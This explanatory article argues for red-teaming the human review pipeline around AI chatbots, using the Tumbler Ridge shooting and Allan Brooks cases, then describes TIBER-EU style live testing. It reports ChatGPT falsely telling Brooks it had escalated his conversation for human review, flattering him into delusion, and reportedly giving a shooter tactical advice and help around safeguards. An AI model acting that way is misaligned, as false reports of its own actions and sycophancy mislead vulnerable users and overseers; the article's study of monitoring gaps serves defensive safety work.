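# Red-teaming the human and organizational pipeline around an AI system

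## What is the pipeline around an AI system, and what does red-teaming it mean?

The pipeline around an AI system is the set of people, rules, tools and hand-offs that turn a sign of harm into a decision and an action. For example, a company with a public chatbot runs software that scans conversations for signs of danger, and employs people who read some of those conversations, close some accounts and occasionally call the police.

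Red teaming means testing a system or plan by acting as its adversary would. Most red teaming of AI is model-only, which means testers type prompts into the model (the program that writes the answers) and record whether the answers are harmful. Process red teaming tests the pipeline in the same adversarial way, including the decisions people make in it. The difference matters because a company can lose track of a person who made a dangerous request even if the model refuses that request every time.

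### One case, from flag to incident

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) outlines the pipeline of a service like ChatGPT in enough detail to follow an invented case through it. Suppose a man spends two weeks telling a chatbot about the supervisor who fired him. He never writes a threat, but he asks what time the office usually empties and, a few days later, whether such buildings keep a guard at the side door.

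Software first checks what the man types and how he uses his account, and flags activity for review. OpenAI lists classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. His case is hard because each message looks ordinary, and OpenAI acknowledges that some risks show only as a pattern within a long conversation or across several. If the man shares the chat with a friend, the friend can also report it. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated systems and trained staff review such reports.

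If the software doesn't flag a chat and nobody reports it, the case goes no further. For child sexual exploitation, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* states that expert staff look only when a classifier has flagged potential abuse. Flagging too much also makes more work for reviewers. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the older tool while finding about as many abusive ones. At invideo AI, an early user, one flagged case in four led to a ban, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), but somebody still had to deal with the other three.

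The next step is triage, or sorting by urgency. Software or a shift leader does this, usually with only a category, a confidence score and perhaps the account's history. The man's conversation might get the label "possible violence, medium". Triage then gives it a place in the review queue, the list of flagged items waiting for a decision. While it waits, nobody is acting on it, and the man can keep typing. OpenAI's outline gives no waiting times.

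Then a reviewer opens the case. At OpenAI, reviewers see the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behavior over time, inside a secure system that limits their access to user data. They apply the company's rules, the public part of which is OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). A reviewer can find a violation or a sign of coming violence, pass the case up for closer review, lower its priority or dismiss it. The reviewer has only text as evidence and cannot see whether the man owns a weapon or is writing a crime novel. The decision then goes to whoever acts next.

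If the reviewer finds a serious breach, the next step is account enforcement, which includes warnings, suspensions, bans and measures to keep banned users out. OpenAI aims to revoke access at once, ban the same person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. This work needs different information, mainly whatever links one account to another, and it ends with the account closed and the user aware of it. Some breaches bring a milder response at first. Newsroom America describes escalating penalties for people who look for child abuse material, which begin with a warning, removal of the conversation and a 24-hour pause, and can end with closure of the account or a report to the authorities. A drawback of a ban in the invented case is that the company stops receiving the messages that worried it.

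Escalation means passing a case to someone with more authority or expertise. OpenAI reserves in-depth investigation for a limited subset of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm. Staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. The investigator may be the first person to read the man's two weeks of messages together and connect his question about closing time with his question about the guard. The investigator then passes on a recommendation.

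A referral passes the case to an outside authority such as the police, who know only what the company sends them. OpenAI's threshold is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and its criteria leave room for users who, like the man, never state a target, a means or a time. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that it gave no baseline for comparison. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, the company sent 126,597 child-protection reports in the first half of 2026 to the CyberTipline, the hotline of the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. That is about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of police referrals. Part of the gap is probably due to the evidence, because an image can be matched to a known file,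 while someone has to decide what a conversation means. Neither count shows how many cases the company should have referred but did not. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

The police are one of several recipients. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an option for adults to nominate a friend or relative, whom the company may notify if its systems and reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, reported that parents with linked accounts get a notice when a teenager breaks the rules on violence. In the earlier *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. A reviewer who labels a threat to others as self-harm may therefore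 send it to a relative, or to nobody.

The man can appeal his ban, and OpenAI says it reviews such appeals to confirm the outcome. To do that properly, whoever hears the appeal needs the original conversation, the first reviewer's reasons and the man's explanation. The appeal ends with a restored account or a confirmed ban. In a well-run organization, it also leads to a note to the people who write the rules.

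Incident response begins when something goes wrong that the ordinary stages cannot handle. Suppose the first reviewer dismissed the case, and a week later a detective phones about an attack at the office. An incident lead brings in engineers, lawyers and investigators. They are the first to see the records of every stage side by side, and they have to decide what to preserve, whom to tell and what to change that same day. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, warn that procedures designed for ordinary IT failures may be inadequate here, because telling whether an AI failure concerns security, reliability or safety takes specialist knowledge.

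### Red teaming, penetration testing, audit and exercise

People often use the terms for testing an organization loosely. A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a system, and it produces a list of the ways in and how serious each one is. An audit compares what an organization does with a stated standard, mostly through records and interviews, and needs no adversary. In an exercise, staff practice their response to an invented event, either by talking it through (a tabletop exercise) or by using their real tools and contacts (a live drill). Red teaming can borrow from all of these. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, distinguishes it from penetration testing because it examines an organization's security as a whole, across technology, people and procedures.

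In the man's case, a penetration tester would try to get into the reviewers' software. An auditor would sample last quarter's closed cases and check whether reviewers had followed the escalation rule. Someone running an exercise would tell the incident team that a detective is on the line. A red team would write a conversation like the man's, send it through the service as a seeded case (a test item with a known correct answer, placed among real ones) and watch where it stopped. The test is end-to-end if the red team follows the case to the final action.

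Real assessments do not always fit one category. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provide for a secure on-site environment and discussions with employees. This is closer to an audit than to a red team, though it covers much more than the models' outputs.

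### Where red teaming came from

Red-teaming began in the military. Majumdar and colleagues trace the color to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) ties it to the Cold War, when the presumed enemy was the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had teams act as attackers to assess the security of classified systems. The Pentagon created formal red team units after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which the official inquiry had blamed on a "failure to connect the dots", a fault in how people put information together. By then, long before anyone red-teamed a chatbot, security red teams also tested locks and guards, and they routinely tried to deceive an organization's staff by phone or email.

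### How the term narrowed to prompting

The term "red-teaming" took on a narrower meaning with generative AI. In February 2022, Google DeepMind described using one language model to write test prompts for another, and that August Anthropic reported on crowdworkers it had asked to make its model behave badly. A year later, more than 2,000 volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to get models from eight developers to produce harmful content. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, defined AI red-teaming as a search for flaws "in an AI system" and gave harmful or discriminatory outputs as its first example.

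Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. The dominant method they found was interactive prompting, in which testers try to elicit bad behavior from a finished model and adapt as it responds. People with a security background objected to calling this red-teaming. One of them, whom the researchers call Will, said, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models." Will said the job was to tell a company that it needed a risk assessment. Singh and colleagues see value in prompting, but they also want red teams to examine the conditions inside the organization that builds the model, because red teaming in other fields often reveals organizational gaps that lead to failure. The interviews show that the dispute over the name is about what the tester may question, but 26 interviews cannot establish how common each view is.

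Majumdar and colleagues distinguish micro-level red teaming, which examines the model, from macro-level red teaming, which examines the whole life of the system in seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Macro-level red teaming begins with whether anyone should build the system at all, so it is much wider than process red teaming, which concerns a service already running. The pipeline falls mostly under maintenance, where they mention the weakness of borrowed incident procedures and alert fatigue, in which staff get so many false alarms that they overlook a real one. They say little about the people who read the alerts. They also argue for the framework without test results, and concede that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI.

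Gillespie and colleagues argue that red teaming is itself a sociotechnical system, an arrangement of people and technology in which neither makes sense without the other. Someone decides which harms count, and the salaried employees, volunteers or overseas contractors who do the work may suffer for it, as content moderators have. The essay draws on the group's earlier studies and reports no new data. The parallel with moderation has a practical consequence for testing a review team. If the managers who wrote the reviewers' rules also write the answer key for the seeded cases, the test will miss every error in the rules themselves.

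### The case for testing the model alone

There are good practical reasons to test only the model. Once someone has written the prompts, a computer can run them overnight and after every update without using reviewers' time. Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that this volume had made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built software to help. Model tests also make comparison easier. Anyone can compare two models with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Two companies' review queues are harder to compare because they differ in their rules, their staffing and the cases that reach them. Red teams are also expensive, as Gillespie and colleagues note, and possibly too expensive for a small company.

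These are strong reasons to test the model first and often, but a model test can't show how the pipeline performs. The answers the man receives are the same whether a reviewer opens his case within the hour or never. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks aimed only at a model may not carry over to the finished product, and that testers who ignore the components around the model will probably miss important weaknesses. The components they name are all software (input filters, databases and other cloud resources), so a test that engineers would call "end-to-end" can still stop where a person takes over.

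The gap in comparability between pipeline tests and model benchmarks is also smaller than it looks. A company that plants the same cases each quarter can calculate a miss rate, the share of cases needing action that a stage lets pass, and track it over time. Measuring a miss rate takes far more work than producing a benchmark score because people have to write believable cases and other people have to judge them, so it makes sense to choose the targets carefully.

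The natural targets are four processes, and the invented man passes through all of them. The review queue determines whether anyone reads his conversation in time and recognizes what it is. Escalation determines whether a worried reviewer can reach someone with the power to call the police. Account review covers the ban, the checks that should keep him from returning under another name, and the appeal that should restore his access if he was in fact writing a novel. Incident response starts with the detective's call, when the company has to find out within hours what its staff knew.

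## Which failures does testing only the model miss?

Testing only the model misses failures in how the company handles a worrying conversation afterward. Staff may never read it, a reviewer may have no way to get it to someone with authority, or the company may fail to recognize the same user a month later. The public record is detailed enough to follow two 2025 cases at OpenAI stage by stage. In one, OpenAI banned a user who later committed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. In the other, a Canadian businessman named Allan Brooks tried to report that ChatGPT had drawn him into weeks of delusion.

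The evidence is uneven. For Tumbler Ridge, it consists of a letter from the company, press reports that rely on insiders, court complaints and the company's denials. The conversations are still under seal. Brooks's side of his case is well documented because he kept his transcripts and his emails to customer support, and let a former OpenAI researcher analyze them, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI's staff made of his complaint.

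### Tumbler Ridge: the first account

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at the local secondary school, before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia reports eight dead, including an educator and five children aged 11 to 13, and 27 wounded.

Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's software flagged the account. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained in a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether the company should refer the account to the police.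 OpenAI banned the account in June but did not refer it because, O'Leary wrote, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

Up to the ban, the pipeline worked roughly as its designers intended. The software picked out one account on a service with hundreds of millions of users, people read the conversations, and the user lost her account. Testing only the model would have shown none of this. Engineers can test the classifier separately by feeding it sample conversations, and in this case it would have passed.

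The public accounts disagree about what the flag was for. OpenAI described the category as "furtherance of violent activities", according to AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The plaintiffs suing the company describe a flag for "gun violence activity and planning". The province went further when it announced that it had hired lawyers, referring to "explicit, flagged threats". The difference matters because O'Leary's explanation depends on the absence of planning. If the label the reviewers saw included the word "planning", somebody should have had to write down why it did not apply. Still, software puts such labels on many accounts, and a label is weak evidence of what one user wrote.

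The threshold is similarly loose. The Decoder reported that an OpenAI spokesperson gave it as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", while O'Leary wrote of planning. A person can be dangerous without having typed out a plan, so two careful reviewers working from these two wordings could reach opposite decisions on the same file. A red team would have to start from the exact text reviewers were using in June 2025.

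### Who decided against calling the police?

OpenAI admits that it considered a referral but decided against it. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the banned account, according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

What happened inside the company is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Summaries of that report differ on who decided against it. The Decoder wrote that management did, while Fortune (2026) wrote that the employees themselves did.

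Seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026, alleging that a safety team had urged OpenAI's leaders to notify the authorities and that the leaders chose to close the account instead. In September, thirty more people who had been at the school that day, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) details their new allegation that OpenAI's investigators had found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled them. One complaint attributes the decision to Lehane or someone in his chain of command "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but does not know at first hand.

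Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations considerations play no part. In the statement as Bond quotes it, Kwon does not deny that investigators recommended a referral. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, has blamed the concentration of authority over safety inside the company, but he had left by then and is giving his opinion of the structure, not testimony about the case.

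British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province, too, accuses OpenAI's leadership of rejecting advice from the company's review team. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI has asked the San Francisco court to dismiss the victims' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia.

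The competing versions call for different fixes. If OpenAI is right, its staff applied a rule that set the bar too high, and the company needs a better rule. O'Leary wrote that it had since made its criteria more flexible and would refer the same account today. If the plaintiffs are right, the trained investigators reached the right answer and somebody senior overruled them. A more flexible rule would then change little, because the rule did not decide the case. A process red team could distinguish the two situations by submitting a series of seeded cases and recording what each stage recommended and what the company finally did. The results would point to senior staff if they regularly rejected recommendations to refer, and to the rule if nobody recommended referral in the first place. Testing the model would not reveal either problem, because the model took no part in the decision.

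O'Leary wrote in her late February letter that OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioral and police experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria. At least the start of that work would therefore have come before the attack. If the new criteria were already in force by then, OpenAI had a record of an account that it would have referred to the police under those criteria. O'Leary gave no dates for the changes and did not mention whether anyone reviewed old bans. Such a review would have taken a lot of work, and might have been unfair to people banned long ago for things they had since stopped doing. But a process test can find this kind of gap with little work. Testers could apply the new rule to twenty cases closed before the change, then check whether anyone in the organization is responsible for acting on those where the decision would now be different.

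### Tumbler Ridge: the second account

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened another account and kept using ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had a system for detecting people who open new accounts after being banned for violent activity. The system did not catch her. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police.

Two things may have gone wrong. The company did not connect the new account with the old one, so what it had learned in June did not help. It also seems to have received no warning from the new conversations, or at least none that led anyone to the account. O'Leary did not say whether software had flagged anything on the new account. She promised to address both problems by improving the detection of repeat offenders and periodically checking the thresholds at which the software flags possible violence.

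The plaintiffs describe the same events as a choice. According to Futurism, their suits accuse OpenAI of inviting the banned user back "onto the platform after deactivating their account". The admitted facts show only that a check existed and failed once, without indicating how many other banned users it had stopped.

Model tests are particularly poor at finding this failure. A tester normally opens a new session for each prompt so that earlier exchanges don't affect the answer, which means every test begins with a user who has no history. OpenAI had banned one user in June 2025, and the harm came from treating her as a new customer. However many prompts testers write, the model's answers won't show that the rest of the system has lost the record of a ban. To find the fault, a tester has to get banned and then try to come back.

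### Allan Brooks: the conversation and the classifiers

Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, began talking to ChatGPT about mathematics in May 2025. Over some 300 hours and more than a million words, the chatbot persuaded him that he had discovered a powerful new formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did with it. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he broke free of these beliefs after about three weeks with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

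Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years and left before these events, then read the whole transcript. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) tells the story backwards, beginning with Brooks's attempts to report what had happened. The first failure in the pipeline was the model's.

A model test could have found that failure if it was long enough. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London have since built a test of roughly this kind, in which they played an invented user with symptoms of psychosis. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model slowed things down. Gemini had helped Brooks out of his delusion, so one good conversation is poor evidence about a model. The researchers would probably have learned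 much less from a single prompt. Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue in *JMIR Mental Health* that the mental health risk of using a chatbot develops over time and that benchmarks should reflect this.

The next stage is detection. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had worked with MIT on classifiers that rate how a chatbot treats its user, for example whether it agrees with everything, and had made them freely available. Adler ran them on Brooks's transcript. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. Adler concluded, in an interview with Nolan, that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

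That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the percentages have no baseline. A chatbot that flatters everybody might score 60% in a conversation about holiday plans, so an alarm set to go off at high scores would flag many contented users. Second, Adler was working from outside OpenAI. Landymore noted that the company had not said whether it used the classifiers in its live service, so they may never have been meant to raise an alarm there. But the narrower claim holds up well. A tool existed that gave a strong reading on this conversation, the conversation ran for weeks, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI looked at it until Brooks complained.

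Anyone with the transcript and the classifiers can check whether the classifiers react, as Adler did, without involving the organization. Whether the reaction reaches a person depends on how the organization routes alerts and whose job it is to review them. A red team would test this by running a planted test conversation of the same type through the live service, then asking who had received an alert and when.

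### Allan Brooks: the complaint

When Brooks understood what had happened, he told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now". Brooks was suspicious and pressed it, and ChatGPT answered that his words of distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had raised another manually. When he asked about progress a few hours later, it said the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

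All of this was invented, because ChatGPT could not send a conversation to a human reviewer and had no information about whether any automatic flag existed. Adler knew the company's systems well, but he found the replies so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether the product had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. Adler mentions another user who, like Brooks, relied on such a channel. This man, who died in a confrontation with police in April 2025, had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

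Testing the model could have helped a good deal here. A tester can ask a chatbot to report a conversation, in fifty different phrasings, and count how often it claims to have done so. But the transcript alone doesn't show that the claim is false, because the same claim would be true in a product with a working report function. The tester has to know what the pipeline can do, and Adler had to ask. A team that scores answers only for harmful content would pass this one, since a promise of human help reads like good behavior.

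Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, saying he wanted to "formally report a deeply troubling experience". He described the psychological effect on him and offered the full transcripts. After some exchanges with an automated screener, he received a personal reply explaining how to change what ChatGPT called him and remembered about him. Brooks asked whether anyone had read his email, called it "a serious report of psychological harm" and requested immediate escalation to the Trust & Safety or legal team. The second reply was a general note about chatbots' mistakes, with advice to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He wrote a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and again got no response to the details.

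Adler has some sympathy for the support staff, who face an enormous number of messages and many of whom have no training for users in crisis. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress. That answer addresses only the model and leaves open whether a customer who sent the same three emails today would reach Trust & Safety. Testing the model couldn't show this, because Brooks had stopped talking to it by then. The natural test is to send the emails under an invented name, with the knowledge of someone senior, and see who ends up reading them.

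### Six kinds of pipeline failure

The two cases suggest six kinds of failure, which differ in what has to change afterwards.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Where it appears | A test that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed signal | Evidence of harm enters the service, and neither software nor staff recognize it | Possibly the conversations on the second Tumbler Ridge account | Seeded conversations that contain the evidence |
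| Lost hand-off | A person or a tool recognizes the problem, but the case never reaches whoever should act next | Brooks's emails; on Adler's reading, the classifiers too | A seeded complaint that testers follow to its last reader |
| Wrong threshold | The right people see the case, and the rule tells them to do too little or too much | The June 2025 referral decision, on OpenAI's account | Seeded cases just above and just below the line |
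| Lack of capacity | Staff know what to do but lack the time or training to do it | Possibly the replies to Brooks | The same seeded case in a quiet week and a busy one |
| Lost memory of past violations | An earlier decision is missing when the same person comes back | The second Tumbler Ridge account | A tester who returns after a ban |
| Safeguard on paper | The company or its product describes a protection that does not operate | ChatGPT's promise of human review | A request that staff show the safeguard working |

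One event can fit more than one row, and often only a test can show which is correct. For example, Brooks would have received the same emails whether the fault was in the hand-off or in capacity. If support agents had no route to the Trust & Safety team, the hand-off was at fault, and hiring more agents would only have sped up the generic replies. If they had a route but too many other messages to answer, the fault was capacity. Sending the same complaint at quiet and busy times can distinguish the two, because a missing route would block the complaint even when the queue is short.

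The referral decision is harder to place because its row depends on whose account is true. In OpenAI's account, it belongs under thresholds. The plaintiffs say that the company's experts applied its referral criteria, but that the criteria then had no effect on the outcome, which would make the referral rule a safeguard only on paper. British Columbia makes a broader accusation of the same kind when it calls OpenAI's advertised protections "inadequate and unenforced". An inadequate safeguard operates but does too little, and a company can improve it by redesigning it, whereas an unenforced one may be so well designed that anyone who reads only the policy will approve it. OpenAI's check for returning users failed in the case that mattered most, but nothing published suggests that it existed only on paper. Judging it would require knowing how many returning users it catches out of a known number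 who try.

Testing only the model covers a small part of this table. It can expose a false promise in a chatbot's answers, if the tester knows the truth, and it can produce the long conversations that a signal test needs. The other failures occur in software that handles accounts, in rules that staff apply, and in messages between colleagues.

The classification is also biased, since it comes from two cases at one company, both of which became public because the company did too little. Cases where a company does too much, such as closing a novelist's account or reporting a teenager to the police over a dark joke, also result from a wrong threshold but rarely make the news. The table would be a poor guide if an organization used it only to look for cases where it should have done more. It also omits failures that happened to hurt nobody, which are probably the most common.

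### Did hindsight make the signals look clearer than they were?

The reviewers of the June 2025 account did not know, as readers now do, what its owner would do eight months later. They saw a stranger's descriptions of gun violence on a service where many people write thrillers, describe video games or say terrible things when they are angry.

An invented example shows why it is hard to decide which accounts to refer to the police. Suppose that reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent material of about this seriousness, and that five of the users will go on to attack someone. Referring every account would catch all five, but it would also send the police 9,995 reports about people who would have hurt nobody. A stricter rule might refer 100 accounts and catch two of the five. The police could look into 100 reports properly, but the rule would miss the other three attackers, and after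 each attack somebody would find the file and ask why the company had kept quiet. Neither rule is obviously wrong, so one missed attacker is weak evidence that a threshold was in the wrong place, however terrible the result.

OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today has the same problem. O'Leary made it sixteen days after the killings, when everyone who contributed to it knew the outcome, so any other conclusion would have been surprising. The statement gives little indication of what a reviewer would do with a similar file from an unknown user. A seeded case is a better measure because the reviewer does not know the outcome. The red team would have to change the details so that nobody recognizes Tumbler Ridge, and mix in files from banned users who, as far as anyone knows, harmed no one. If reviewers refer both kinds equally often, the new criteria have made them more cautious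 but no better at telling the cases apart.

Some of the evidence predates the attack. OpenAI considered the conversations serious enough for a ban, and the Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen people discussed calling the police. So at least some of them saw warning signs at the time. But a long discussion among a dozen people is also what one would expect if the case was close, which gives the hindsight argument some support. The most useful records would be what those people wrote to one another that week, especially any estimate of how likely violence was.

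The hindsight argument is mainly an objection to harsh judgments about thresholds and missed signals, where someone had to guess what a user would do. It is much weaker for the other failures. OpenAI had already decided by the end of June 2025 that Van Rootselaar should not be using ChatGPT, so noticing her return did not require predicting violence. Brooks told the support team plainly that he had suffered serious harm and which department he wanted, so forwarding his email did not require a prediction either.

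A referral may not have prevented the attack. British Columbia's lawyers wrote that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". It could have, but the police would have had to take the report seriously, find her and have legal grounds to act, and the effect would have had to last for eight months. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, cautioned after the first suits that "what causes somebody to commit an atrocity is often not clear". OpenAI's lawyers make a similar point in their motions, although they offer it as a reason to hold the trial in British Columbia. They argue that the case involves local police, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A test of OpenAI's pipeline can establish whether a case that meets the company's own criteria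 reaches the police, and how long that takes, but not what the police would have done.

### Were the model's own replies at fault?

The other objection, a strong one, is that these accounts put too much weight on queues and referrals when the chatbot itself behaved badly. The first seven lawsuits call ChatGPT a defective product and claim that the model in use, GPT-4o, "was built to accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". According to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones reported in September 2026, without disclosing its sources, that ChatGPT had given Van Rootselaar tactical advice and helped her get around its safeguards. OpenAI did not respond to the news agency's requests for comment. If the report is accurate, this was a failure that model testing is meant to catch, and a better-tested model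 would have given her less help.

The objection is even stronger in Brooks's case. If ChatGPT had told him in the first week that his formula was nonsense, he would have had nothing to report, and the weak support desk would not have mattered to him. The simulated-patient study suggests that OpenAI's newer model does better with delusional users. Improving the model probably protects more people in Brooks's position than any reform of customer support, because most people in the middle of a delusion don't write to support.

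Even so, a better model would have left most of the Tumbler Ridge sequence unchanged. If ChatGPT had refused every violent request in June 2025 and urged the user to seek help, the software could still have flagged her messages, because she wrote them regardless of the answers. Reviewers would have read them and applied the same threshold, and she could have opened the same second account after the ban. She might have received less practical help, but the police would have known no more than they did.

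The pipeline can also use the model's replies as evidence. Adler's classifiers mainly rated what ChatGPT wrote, not what Brooks typed. If a chatbot gives a teenager tactical advice, monitoring software could flag the reply even if the question was too vague to trigger anything. If Mother Jones is right about the conversations, the second account contained such replies, so the model failed and the monitoring then missed the signal. Testing the model would reveal that it can produce such a reply, but it takes a separate test to learn whether anybody at the company finds out when a real user receives one. A company that runs only the first test could know about the weakness for months without learning whom it had affected.

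On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs on December 8, except for passages on weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had argued for keeping all of them sealed. Corley called the chatbot's replies to "an individual who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" a central issue in the cases. Outsiders should then be able to compare the logs with OpenAI's description of the first account and judge how much planning it contained. The logs will not include what the dozen or so employees said to each other in June 2025, so the dispute over who refused the referral will depend on internal messages and sworn testimony.

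## How is a working organization tested safely?

Testers can probe a working organization safely if a few insiders know about the test, watch it throughout and have the power to stop it. The insiders need that power because the organization keeps doing its real work during the test. A test case planted by the testers takes reviewers' time away from real cases, and if it contains an invented threat, someone may call the police.

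Banks and their supervisors have worked on this problem for years, and their public method is called TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming). The current version, the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), describes covert attacks on a bank's live systems, in which hired testers target people and procedures as well as computers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires significant banks to undergo such a test at least every three years, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the binding details, which follow TIBER-EU closely and also cover large insurers, trading venues and payment firms.

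These documents set rules and report no results, so they show what experienced supervisors consider necessary but not whether the tests have made any bank safer. They also weren't written for a queue of chatbot conversations.

### From choosing a function to replaying the test

A bank starts by listing its critical or important functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously damage its finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The ECB suggests ten at most. For each system behind a function, the bank sets an objective for the testers to reach. At an AI company, the function to protect is getting a dangerous conversation to someone who can act on it in time. "Clearing the review queue within a day" would be a poor choice of function, since a team can clear the queue by dismissing everything in it.

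An outside firm then studies who attacks organizations like this one, and how, and proposes scenarios. The regulation requires at least three, and only one may rest on an imagined future threat. Otherwise testers could spend months on a theoretically possible attack that no criminal would bother to try. An AI company can draw on court records, research into how people behave before an attack, and its own closed cases. The closed cases are not enough by themselves because they leave out incidents the company never noticed.

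The bank's management body approves the scope in writing. Without permission, much of what the testers do would be a crime. Their contracts forbid acts such as destroying equipment, entering systems outside the scope, disclosing the results, and threatening or bribing employees. The regulation also normally requires outside testers to have five references from earlier tests, a manager with at least five years in the field, and insurance against their own negligence.

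The control team runs the test. Everyone else who defends the bank, including staff at its suppliers, belongs to the "blue team" and doesn't know about the test. In practice the bank appoints the head of the control team near the start, because that person finalizes the scope and chooses the scenarios. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) recommends keeping the team as small as possible and usually including a senior executive, to whom the head can escalate hard decisions in confidence. The ECB's weekly estimates add up to between 410 and 950 hours for the head of the team, and between 250 and 530 for each other member, over about 14 months. A small AI company would need a test that takes less work.

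The control team can pause or end the test at any time. It lets staff escalate an alarm as far as is safe, because their response is part of what the test measures. It steps in when the response is about to do damage or involve outsiders. The guidance's examples are defenders shutting down critical servers, reporting the incident to the bank's supervisor or filing a police report. The head of the control team then pauses the test and reveals as little as possible, so that the test can resume. The regulation also requires the bank to plan for damage by its own defenders as well as by the testers. In a review pipeline, the testers only write messages, so the person most likely to cause harm is a conscientious reviewer who believes them.

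The active phase lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers log every action and report to the control team at least once a week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access they failed to gain, and record it. Leg-ups are useful in a pipeline because an early failure would otherwise hide later ones. If the software doesn't flag a planted conversation, the control team can record the miss, put the conversation into the review queue by hand and see what the reviewers do.

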